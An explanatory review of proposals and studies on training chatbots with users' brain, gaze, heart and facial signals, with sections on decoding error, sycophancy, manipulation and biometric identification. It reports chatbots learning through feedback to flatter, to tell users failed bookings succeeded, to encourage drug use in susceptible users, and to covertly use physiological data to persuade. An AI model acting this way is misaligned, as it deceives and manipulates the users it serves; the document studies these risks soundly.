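Stopping at the wrong moment could matter a great deal to someone who can't speak. If the decoder mistook dissatisfaction for satisfaction one time in five, and its errors were independent, the system would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of accepting one of five images on behalf of a person who disliked them all.

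*MindPilot* (2026) describes a similar loop with a different goal. The system generates images and uses the viewer's EEG to search for ones that steer brain activity towards a chosen response. The method is technically close to searching for an image the viewer likes, but the difference matters a great deal to the viewer because the target need not be anything they want.

### Two proposals for training chatbots

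In 2026 researchers proposed "reinforcement learning from brain feedback", which would reward a language model according to its effect on a listener's brain. Software would estimate the listener's mental state from EEG throughout an answer, so a single reply could receive many rewards instead of one rating. The total reward would combine how well the model predicts the listener's state, a measure the researchers call cognitive resonance, and the goals of the application. They describe the brain signal as involuntary and noisy. They have built a prototype and outlined how they would test it, but they present the method's benefits as hypotheses.

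The researchers mainly hope that a model trained with EEG would keep its communication skills once the EEG is removed. Most users would then never need a headset, and a small group of wearers would shape how the chatbot speaks to everyone else. The researchers also suggest that data from everyday use with EEG could help build better decoders. They acknowledge that the line between empathy and persuasion needs study. Much would depend on the application's goals, since a company selling something could reward the model for producing brain responses that come before a purchase.

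Donoso's proposal is more modest about whose brains to record. His "reinforcement learning from human brain" would add EEG or brain scans to sessions in which annotators already rate a model's answers. The model would learn to increase the average of

r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the score from an ordinary reward model. B is a number derived from brain activity that reflects how much the annotator values the answer, and α sets its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In it, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. With α at zero, the formula becomes standard RLHF. Because nobody can scan an annotator's reaction to every possible answer, a second model could predict B from existing recordings.

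Donoso also suggests using signs of confidence in the brain to give more weight to ratings the annotator was sure about, and eye tracking to link a reaction to a particular part of an answer. Asking annotators how sure they are would be a much cheaper way to measure confidence. He argues that EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session, but EEG mainly records the outer layer of the brain. Some of the signals he finds most promising come from deep regions such as the ventral striatum, which responds to expected rewards, and measuring them would require an annotator to lie still in an MRI scanner.

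He also cites a useful test from Mineault and colleagues, who say brain data are worth collecting if they become cheaper than behavioural data or if they contain information that behaviour can't reveal. The experiments so far give little sign of either. Researchers could have asked nearly all of these participants what they thought, and usually did. The best candidate for an exception is the person Zhang and colleagues have in mind, who has clear preferences but no easy way to express them. Donoso suggests that their study may provide early evidence for using brain signals in alignment, but it tested only live adaptation, so it can't show that training on those signals works.

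### The cost of decoding errors

Both proposals would train a model with a signal that is often wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random.

Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. If each choice for A counts as +1 and each choice for B as −1, the average is 0.1. Now replace the stated choices with guesses from an EEG decoder that is right 65% of the time, whichever answer a person prefers. The average becomes

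0.65 × 0.1 − 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.03

The signal has shrunk to 0.3 of its original size, but the decoder's guesses vary as much as the stated choices did, since each is still +1 or −1. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a signal 0.3 times as large takes 1/0.3², or about 11, times as many labels. If 400 stated choices would be enough to detect A's lead, it would take about 4,400 of the decoder's guesses. The multiplier falls to 2.8 at 80% accuracy and rises to 100 at 55%.

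Random errors therefore mean that a company needs much more feedback, but it could collect enough if users supplied the signals without any effort. Someone who would never answer 11 questions might wear a headset for an afternoon. A company with a poor decoder also has a reason to record more people for longer.

Zhuang and colleagues note that an unexpected or unusual event can trigger the kind of brain response they used, even when it has nothing to do with the task. They trained their driving program to avoid scenes that would provoke a strong response. This makes sense when a car ahead brakes suddenly, because the event is both surprising and dangerous. In a conversation, the most surprising answer may be a correct one that contradicts what the reader believed. A chatbot trained to avoid provoking strong brain responses could therefore learn not to tell people they are wrong. Because this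 error is systematic, training on more recordings would reinforce it rather than correct it.

Recordings can also leave some people out. Zhuang and colleagues excluded 12 of their 32 recruits because of motion sickness in the simulator or insufficient engagement with the driving. Among those who remain, people whose brain responses are easier to decode have more influence. If a decoder is right 90% of the time for one person and 55% for another, their average signals shrink to 0.8 and 0.1 of their original size, so the first person's preferences would count eight times as much in a simple average. Thumbs-up ratings avoid this imbalance because each counts the same whoever gives it. People whose brain responses are hard to decode can't correct it by reacting more clearly.

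## What happens to users when a system is optimised for their reactions

Even a perfect decoder would show only how a user reacted to an answer in the moment, and the answer that gets the best reaction may not be the one that helps the user most.

### Why a system might learn to flatter

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A reply that points out the flaw is worth 8 points to them, but it stings, so their reaction scores only 3. A flattering reply is worth 5, because it offers some useful encouragement, and their reaction scores 7. A system rewarded only for the reaction learns to flatter, and the user gets 3 points less value each time.

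The usual penalty for moving away from the original model weakens this effect but does not reverse it. With the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the size of the penalty. If the two replies start equally likely, the flattering one earns 4 more in reward, and β is 2, the odds of flattery become e^(4/2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the system flatters 88% of the time.

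Adding a separate measure of value to the reward helps more. If value and reaction count equally, the flattering reply still scores higher, 6 to 5.5. The candid reply scores higher only when value makes up more than about 57% of the reward. But a developer who could measure value that well would have less need for the reactions.

### Rewards for changing the user

A system can also raise its reward by changing the user so that they react better to whatever it supplies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions to cover this. In the extended model, the reward depends on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can alter.

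In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would initially rate exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system earns whatever Bob feels at each moment, n steps of exposure bring it

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. Over any longer period, the system does best by converting him.

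Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The mathematics also can't show which changes are bad, because the same numbers could describe a tutor who gets a reluctant child to enjoy reading.

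Bodily reactions are especially prone to this problem because they reflect only the person's present state. Someone rating an answer can at least consider whether they will still be glad of it next month, but a widening pupil doesn't reflect that kind of judgment.

### The case for bodily reactions

Bodily reactions might correct some of the flaws in users' ratings. A confused student may politely say an explanation was fine, and someone discussing a painful subject may type "I'm OK" while their heart races. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that use such signals to help people who want help. Some support people under stress, and one uses skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when to offer help with a survey.

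Bodily reactions may also be harder to fake than typed feedback, since few people could produce a brain response to match insincere praise on demand. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users tended to praise chatbots for going along with inappropriate requests, sometimes to coax them into harmful tasks.

A sincere reaction can still mislead. A user may be genuinely hurt by a candid reply, and a system that treated that hurt as a penalty would wrongly learn to avoid candour. Signs of confusion or distress may therefore be more useful as a prompt to ask the user what is wrong than as a reward signal.

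### A chatbot that secretly received heart rate and pupil size

In a study that appeared in November 2026, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of using such signals when the user has not asked the system to adapt. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors, and each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes. In every conversation, the language model GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of the participant's opinions on an everyday subject such as education or social media.

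In two of the four conversations, the chatbot also received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. It was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants wore the same headset throughout, and the experimenter told them about the sensing only after the second conversation.

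| Measure | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating while sensing was hidden (1–7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which the person moved toward the chatbot's view (whole study) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations after which the person moved away from it (whole study) | 6 | 6 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark (whole study) | 68% | 92% |

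Sensing raised perceived persuasiveness by 1.42 points while it was hidden (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole study, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale, though this estimate is less certain (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

It isn't clear that the signals made the chatbot more persuasive, because turning sensing on also added the instruction to adapt. In a pilot, judges saw adaptation to the speaker's emotions in 251 of 252 comparisons when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction, and in only 38 when it had the instruction alone. But the main study had no condition with the instruction and made-up readings, so the gain could have come from a more assertive style, which would fit the drop in questions. Wei and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately.

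After the experimenter disclosed the sensing, the advantage it gave in persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. This may mean that disclosure protects people, but disclosure always came halfway through the session, so its effect can't be separated from that of having already argued with a chatbot twice. However, ratings dropped abruptly between the second and third conversations rather than gradually, which fits disclosure better than fatigue.

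The two halves did not clearly differ in how far they moved toward the chatbot's view. Knowing about the sensing may have made people think less of the chatbot's arguments without making them harder to persuade. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", which is a problem for any consent rule that relies on disclosure alone.

The experiment tested live adaptation, not training, and the researchers had told GPT-4 Turbo to argue for a position. The results suggest that bodily signals can help a chatbot persuade people when it has been told to. They can't show whether training a chatbot on people's reactions would lead it to start trying to persuade them.

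Information about a user can also change a chatbot's behaviour when nobody has told it to persuade. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a profile of the user placed directly before a question. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified, by about 7 percentage points. The profiles were written text, so it is unknown whether continuous heart-rate readings would have the same effect.

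### Training on reactions that people choose to give

The nearest substitute for evidence about training on involuntary signals is research on reactions users give deliberately, such as heart and thumb emojis. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's reply a "love" reaction, a heart emoji. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

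| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took love reactions from about 100 to only 128 per 100,000 replies. Training for these reactions made the chatbot more cheerful but less helpful, according to the reward model that scored helpfulness. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Training for love reactions also conflicted with safety, because users rarely give them to refusals.

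Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. But people can keep using a chatbot for bad reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in its logs, a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. A company that rewarded long conversations would count these conversations as successes.

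*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for this. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the chatbot learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

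Williams and colleagues found this hard to fix. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to improve the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change. The main limitation is that language models played the users, and the researchers designed these simulated users' feedback to be exploitable. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find such weaknesses where they exist, but not how common they are in real people.

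A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both are the company's own accounts, and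 neither isolates the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI launched the model because users in a small test seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off. If a developer relies on users' reactions both to train a model and to decide whether it is ready, the same bias can go undetected at both steps.

### What later research adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case that user feedback is the main cause of sycophancy. It tested three open models after each stage of their training and found that most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these models learned from fixed sets of preference pairs, so the finding is weak evidence about what happens when a company keeps retraining on its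 own users' reactions.

The effect also depends on which feedback a developer uses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far rewards favoured agreement and found that this bias predicted which way training moved a model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same bias in three collections of human preferences. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often. When a user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, however, people in Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compare answers, they favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

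Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently depending on the role they are given. A developer can ask annotators to put accuracy ahead of comfort, but users can't control their pupil responses to follow such an instruction.

Ratings also miss harm that users haven't noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions received above-average approval. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, often with signs of regret, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. Error-related potentials would also miss such harm, since they depend on the person noticing the mistake.

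The closest follow-up to Meta's experiment concerns Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether they would agree, gain an insight or come back another day. They then used simulated users to compare rewards. The changes below are in percentage points, except for message length.

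| What earned the reward | Predicted return | User agreement | Signs of distress | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | +1.47 | +8.59 | −2.91 | −2.40 |
| 26 signals combined | +1.54 | +1.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted return that the combined reward produced. It also appeared to reduce distress, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less. A developer who tracked only the distress figure would have concluded that users felt better.

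The company then gave a chatbot trained on the combined reward to about 6,700 real users for three weeks and compared them with a similar group using the existing version. The share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and appreciation. A combined reward can apparently avoid the crudest failures, although the test didn't measure symptoms. Zhu and colleagues did not test the agreement-only reward on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people.

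### How far the results carry over to involuntary signals

Ash's simulated users also illustrate the best case for a bodily sensor. If real users grew quieter while their hearts kept racing, a sensor might reveal distress that their messages no longer showed. But the signal is more trustworthy as an independent check on training than as its target, because a chatbot rewarded according to the sensor's readings could increase its reward by steering users away from painful subjects.

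The experiments with heart and thumb reactions give good reason to expect a model to exploit whatever signal trains it, but the resulting behaviour might not be flattery. Unlike a heart emoji, a widening pupil doesn't necessarily express approval, so a chatbot trained to widen pupils might learn to be shocking, suspenseful or hard to follow.

Noisy decoders would slow this process, but a sensor could make up for that by recording a reaction to every reply, whereas Meta's users left a heart on roughly one reply in 1,000. Live signals might also help a model identify susceptible users, which the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did from text alone. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but targeting that emerges from training could be hard to detect.

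The existing experiments on bodily signals can't rule any of this out, because few of them let a trained system then influence the people whose reactions trained it. IFLLM, for instance, used previously collected mouse and gaze recordings. A more direct test would train two chatbots over several rounds, one on volunteers' ratings and the other on their bodily reactions, then check weeks later whether the volunteers' beliefs were accurate and whether they regretted any decisions. This test would need careful safeguards, because it would deliberately give a chatbot the chance to learn to manipulate its users.

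## What these signals reveal about a person, and how reliably

Recordings used to train a model on bodily reactions contain more than the reactions the developer wanted. They can identify the person and sometimes reveal their sex, age or state of health, but they may be a poor guide to what the person felt.

### Recognising people from their recordings

Headsets that track gaze also track head and hand movement, and the largest test of identification so far used movement. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied recordings uploaded to a public leaderboard by 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game about slicing blocks in time with music. The researchers trained a model on five minutes of movement per player, then tested it on movement from a different session. It picked the right player out of the whole pool 94% of the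 time from 100 seconds of movement, and 73% of the time from ten seconds. Height and similar fixed traits can separate people in a group of a few hundred, but Nair and colleagues argue that success on this scale also depends on how each person moves. Everyone was playing the same game, so matching people across different activities could be harder.

The strongest evidence on gaze comes from *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024), by researchers at Meta and Texas State University. They used recordings of 9,202 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that sampled their gaze 72 times a second. Their model compared two 20-second recordings of people following a jumping dot and decided whether both came from the same person. When set to accept the wrong person once in 50,000 comparisons, it rejected the right person 2.4%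 of the time. A similar version given only five seconds of gaze rejected the right person 42% of the time. The two recordings were made close together in time, and the researchers expect worse results over longer gaps.

Much of this accuracy came from the anatomy of the eye. A person's line of sight differs from the axis through the centre of the pupil by a small angle that varies between people. In a comparison of models trained for less time, one that received only the line of sight from both eyes rejected the right person 93% of the time. Adding the pupil's axis cut this to 18%. A webcam that estimates only a point on the screen, like the one used for IFLLM, would probably reveal much less about identity.

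Confirming a claimed identity is also easier than identifying an unknown person among many. At one false match per 50,000 comparisons, a search through a million people would produce about 20 wrong matches. Lohr and colleagues estimate that gaze identification would fall to chance in a pool of about 148,000 people. But they extrapolated from pools of at most 5,000, using a type of curve that must eventually reach zero. A large pool offers little protection against someone who knows the person's employer or home town and has only a few hundred candidates to check.

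EEG can identify people too, although the tests are much smaller. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used public recordings of 9 and 54 people who imagined moving parts of their bodies in two separate sessions. The best method matched a single attempt from the second session to the right person 90.8% of the time in both groups, compared with 11.1% and 1.9% for guessing. With another method, combining 50 attempts raised accuracy from 88% to 100% in the smaller group and from 83% to 91% in the larger one. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) cites a higher figure, 99% among 102 people, but concludes that identification over long periods and outside the laboratory remains difficult.

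### Why deleting names is not enough

Matching two recordings to the same person does not by itself reveal that person's name. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated 34 kinds of brain data from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for the risk of a match and the risk of revealing a name.

| Type of data | Singling a person out | Working out who they are |
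|---|---|---|
| EEG signal | 3 | 2 |
| EEG broken down by frequency | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average EEG response to an event | 3 | 1 |
| fNIRS signal | 2 | 2 |

The third row is the closest to error-related potentials. fNIRS scored lower for singling people out because its readings depend on exact sensor placement. The scores are judgments rather than measurements, and only four specialists joined the final discussion of EEG and fNIRS.

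The scores in the last column are low mainly because outsiders rarely have a collection of brain recordings with names attached. An AI company whose users log in before putting on a headset would have such a collection. The experts were assessing research data that scientists might share, so the low scores do not apply to a company's own records. Whether someone can reasonably link a recording to a person also helps decide whether European data protection law covers it.

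Removing the names from such recordings leaves the identifying pattern, which is part of the signal. Suppose a company removes the names from a year of gaze recordings, and one of its users later logs in to another service that tracks gaze. Anyone with both sets of data could match the patterns and use a single named recording to identify all of that person's unnamed ones. *Privacy Preservation and Identity Tracing Prevention in AI-Driven Eye Tracking* (2025) describes the same risk for students' eye-tracking records after a school has removed their ID numbers.

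### Sex, health and interests

The methods that identify people can also estimate their traits. A developer can keep the same recordings and algorithm and simply replace each person's identity with a label such as "male" or "female", as Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion, gaze and facial data from headsets. Of these papers, 62 tested ways to extract personal information:

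| What the researchers tried to infer | Papers (some covered several) |
|---|---|
| Identity | 49 |
| Health or physiology | 8 |
| Demographic traits | 8 |
| Mental or emotional state | 7 |
| Behaviour, intentions or preferences | 3 |

The evidence about health and interests is therefore much thinner than the evidence about identity. Only one of the 62 papers used facial movements.

Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, measured how well a classifier could guess people's sex from the data held by systems that log them in by their behaviour. These systems turn a recording into a short list of numbers that describes the person. From these numbers alone, the classifier was correct up to 77.8% of the time for gaze, in a dataset of 322 people, and 94.8% for voice, in a dataset of 1,251. On two other gaze datasets, the same kind of model reached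 only about 66%, so the risk from gaze depends heavily on how the recordings were made.

Health is a particular concern with EEG because doctors and researchers already use it to look for illness. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, mention machine-learning systems that use EEG to detect sleep stages and neurological disorders. A company that recorded EEG to learn whether people liked a chatbot's answers could later search the same recordings for signs of such disorders, though the quality of a consumer headset might limit what it could find. Muhaimin and Nagarajan cite research suggesting that linking several sessions from one person makes guesses about their health more reliable.

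### Reading emotion from a face

Many emotion-recognition programs rely on the assumption that certain facial movements go with certain emotions, such as a scowl with anger. Barrett and colleagues challenged this assumption in an influential 2019 review, which Schuchert and Holz cite for the view that expressions are imperfect signals of a mental state and are shaped by culture. People often don't scowl when they are angry, and may scowl when they are only concentrating.

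*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of how often people's faces match their emotions. It combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants and covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people who felt one of these emotions made the expected face only about 22% of the time. The correlation between the face and the emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match.

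Defenders of the traditional view reply that other influences hide the link between emotion and facial expression. People suppress their feelings, follow local customs about showing them, and have different facial muscles. The defenders may be right, but software would still have difficulty inferring emotion, because a camera records only the face that results from all these influences.

A stronger reply is that researchers have looked for too few emotions and too few expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they had felt, and the patterns were broadly similar across cultures. This is good evidence that faces contain information about feelings, but the videos were chosen to provoke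 emotion, and patterns across thousands of reactions can be clear even when a single reaction is hard to read.

A chatbot has to read single reactions, often to fairly dull text. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people each had two conversations with an AI agent and reported how they felt. Facial-recognition software named the right emotion 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A language model that read only their words was right 45% of the time, even though it had more emotions to choose from. When people said they were paying attention, the face software usually reported disgust. The sample is small, but the mistake makes sense because people often look stern when they concentrate.

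Other recent results vary widely:

- In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, men's and women's faces closely tracked how much joy they reported, but not how much sadness.
- In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the program FaceReader estimated how positive people felt. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own reports in one group and 0.87 in another. It did not track how aroused they felt in either group.
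- In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, facial measurements from 40 people had no reliable relationship with how pleasant they found what they saw.

Strong, positive reactions seem to be the easiest to read. Most answers from a chatbot are unlikely to provoke them.

Differences between groups are another source of error. In the cross-cultural study, many facial movements represented similar experiences in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity. A reward based on expression strength would therefore give some cultures more influence than others. The evidence on age is less consistent. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* lists studies in which older people's expressions were weaker than, stronger than, or no different from those of young adults.

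Similarly, a model that judges emotion from voice can seem accurate because it agrees with observers, yet reveal almost nothing about what the user felt. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled for emotion, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the voice model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings.

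The models did better at judging whether speakers felt positive or negative, scoring around 0.3. On the monologues that seemed most personally significant, a language model given the transcripts scored about 0.8. People's words may reveal their feelings well enough without a sensor when they talk about something that matters to them.

### How a poor measure of feeling can still identify someone

Identification depends on what stays the same about a person, whereas reading emotion depends on small changes from moment to moment. A simplified recording has three parts:

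reading = personal baseline + reaction + noise

Suppose people's baselines typically differ by 10 units, a reaction shifts the reading by 1, and random noise shifts it by about 5. The noise makes any single reaction almost impossible to detect. Averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to about 0.5, and positive and negative reactions tend to cancel out. The average is therefore a clear measure of the person's baseline but contains little information about how they reacted to any one answer.

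Real EEG shows a similar imbalance. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan measured the strength of brain rhythms in the smaller of their two groups, differences between people reached 3.24, compared with 0.25 between the movements they imagined.

Training on weak signals is risky for both the model and the user. If software mistakes concentration for disgust, a chatbot trained on its output will lose reward whenever users think hard, and may learn to avoid difficult subjects. An unreliable decoder also needs more recordings of each user, which make that user easier to identify. If the recordings leaked, they could still identify the user years later, because people cannot change traits such as the shape of their eyes.

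### What protection costs

Researchers have tried to remove identifying information while keeping the part of the signal they need. In the table, "task" means recognising imagined movements from EEG and recognising the speaker from voice.

| Protection | What an attacker could infer | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Matching each person's EEG to the group (9 people) | Identity: 90.8% → 15.6% | Accuracy: 71.9% → 64.9% |
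| The same method (54 people) | Identity: 90.8% → 9.9% | Accuracy: 65.1% → 63.0% |
| Adding differential-privacy noise to EEG (9 people) | Identity: 90.8% → 22–34% | Accuracy: 29–36%, where chance is 25% |
| Removing signs of sex from voice features | Sex: 86.1% → 52.1% | Error rate: 0.90% → 0.97% |

The first method, from Muhaimin and Nagarajan, adjusts each person's recordings so that their average and spread match those of the group. It works well against programs that identify people from those statistics. But a neural network using the adjusted signal directly still identified people 83% of the time in the smaller group and 38% in the larger one. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to mathematically limit what the data can reveal, made the EEG almost useless.

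A simpler adjustment, already common in EEG research, removes each person's baseline. It cut identification to 69% and 48% in the two groups and made the decoder more accurate. Removing baselines can help a program recognise what people have in common, so developers have little reason to skip this step. The adjusted data still contains far too much identifying information to be called anonymous.

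Adding noise can protect privacy better when it is more selective. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) describes a method that compresses a gaze recording, adds noise to the compressed version and reconstructs the signal. In a test on 105 people, this made identification much harder and only slightly reduced a program's ability to predict where someone would look 60 milliseconds later. The researchers retrained the identification model on the protected recordings, which makes the test more demanding. They did not test whether the protected gaze could still show which answer a reader preferred.

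Researchers have given many other protections an easier test. Of the 50 papers on protections that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 considered only attackers who did not know that anyone had altered the data, whereas a company's own engineers would know exactly how its protection worked. Only five papers reported results for both unaware and informed attackers.

Keeping only derived features does not solve the problem by itself. Lohr and colleagues identified people from estimated gaze directions rather than pictures of their eyes, and Khan and colleagues inferred sex from lists of numbers. Khan and colleagues could remove most signs of sex from voice features with almost no downside, as the table shows. With gaze, their best method for the most revealing model only reduced the accuracy of inferring sex from 77.8% to 69.9%. One method made a typing-based login system almost useless,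 raising its error rate from 12% to 45%.

Processing data on the user's device keeps the raw recording away from the company and need not make the signal less accurate. How well this protects the user depends on what the device sends out and whether the user can trust its maker. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) argue in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* that removing the lens from an eye tracker does not by itself protect identity. Only three of the 50 papers on protections present methods meant to protect people before a sensor records them, such as covering an eye tracker.

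For training, a device could send only the final reward for each answer and delete everything else. That would remove most of the information about the person but make mistakes harder to find. If the software misclassified concentration as disgust, the company would see only a low reward and have no recording to check.

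## What companies collect and what users say they accept

Few people outside a company can check what its devices send out or what its engineers do with the data. Most people have to rely on what the company publishes, and some publications are much better evidence than others. When Meta trained a chatbot on "love" reactions, its researchers published their method and results, which is good evidence that the training happened. An advertisement shows only what a company wanted customers to believe. A privacy policy shows what a company has reserved the right to do, which may be much more than it does.

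The evidence that companies train AI on users' involuntary signals is mostly relatively weak. Hume AI, a voice-technology company in New York, advertised a product that learned from users' reactions, and other companies have policies that could allow such training. Neither the advertisements nor the policies prove that anyone has trained a product on sale in this way.

### Hume AI's promise to learn from reactions

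Hume launched its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) in March 2024. Businesses build EVI into their own apps and phone lines, so the people who talk to it are often another company's customers. EVI measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of a person's speech and adjusts its reply in real time, for example by sounding apologetic when the person is frustrated.

Hume AI's product page also described EVI as a system that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* (2024) says that it "continuously learns" from them. In *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, the chief executive, Alan Cowen, complained that "superficial human ratings" were holding AI back. He wanted AI to learn "directly from proxies of human happiness" and to update itself with every new person it talked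 to.

Taken literally, this means that one caller's sigh could change the model that later callers speak to. But Hume gave no training method or results in any of these announcements, and the wording would also fit a model trained beforehand on recordings of other people. Marketplace (2024) reported that the training data came from podcasts, other media and Hume's own psychology experiments. Cowen also told Marketplace that the technology "learns from you over time", which a system can do by storing notes about a user without changing its weights. Hume later used reinforcement learning to teach EVI 3 the "preferred qualities" of human voices, but such preferences could come from paid raters as easily as from users.

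Hume's data policies contradict one another on whether the company trains its models on customers' data. Hume AI's *API Data Usage Policy* (2023) ruled out using this data to train the company's general models, but it predates EVI. According to Hume AI's *Privacy*, a page for developers that does cover EVI, the company uses anonymised EVI conversations to improve its models unless the developer switches this off. Further down the same page, Hume promises not to train on any data that customers send through its API, the connection between their software and Hume's. EVI is itself an API, so it is unclear which statement applies to it.

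Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 5 October, give the company a perpetual licence to use customers' data to "train, retrain, tune" and otherwise improve its products, though a separately signed order can override this. The licence doesn't show that Hume currently trains on customers' calls or uses callers' tone of voice as a reward.

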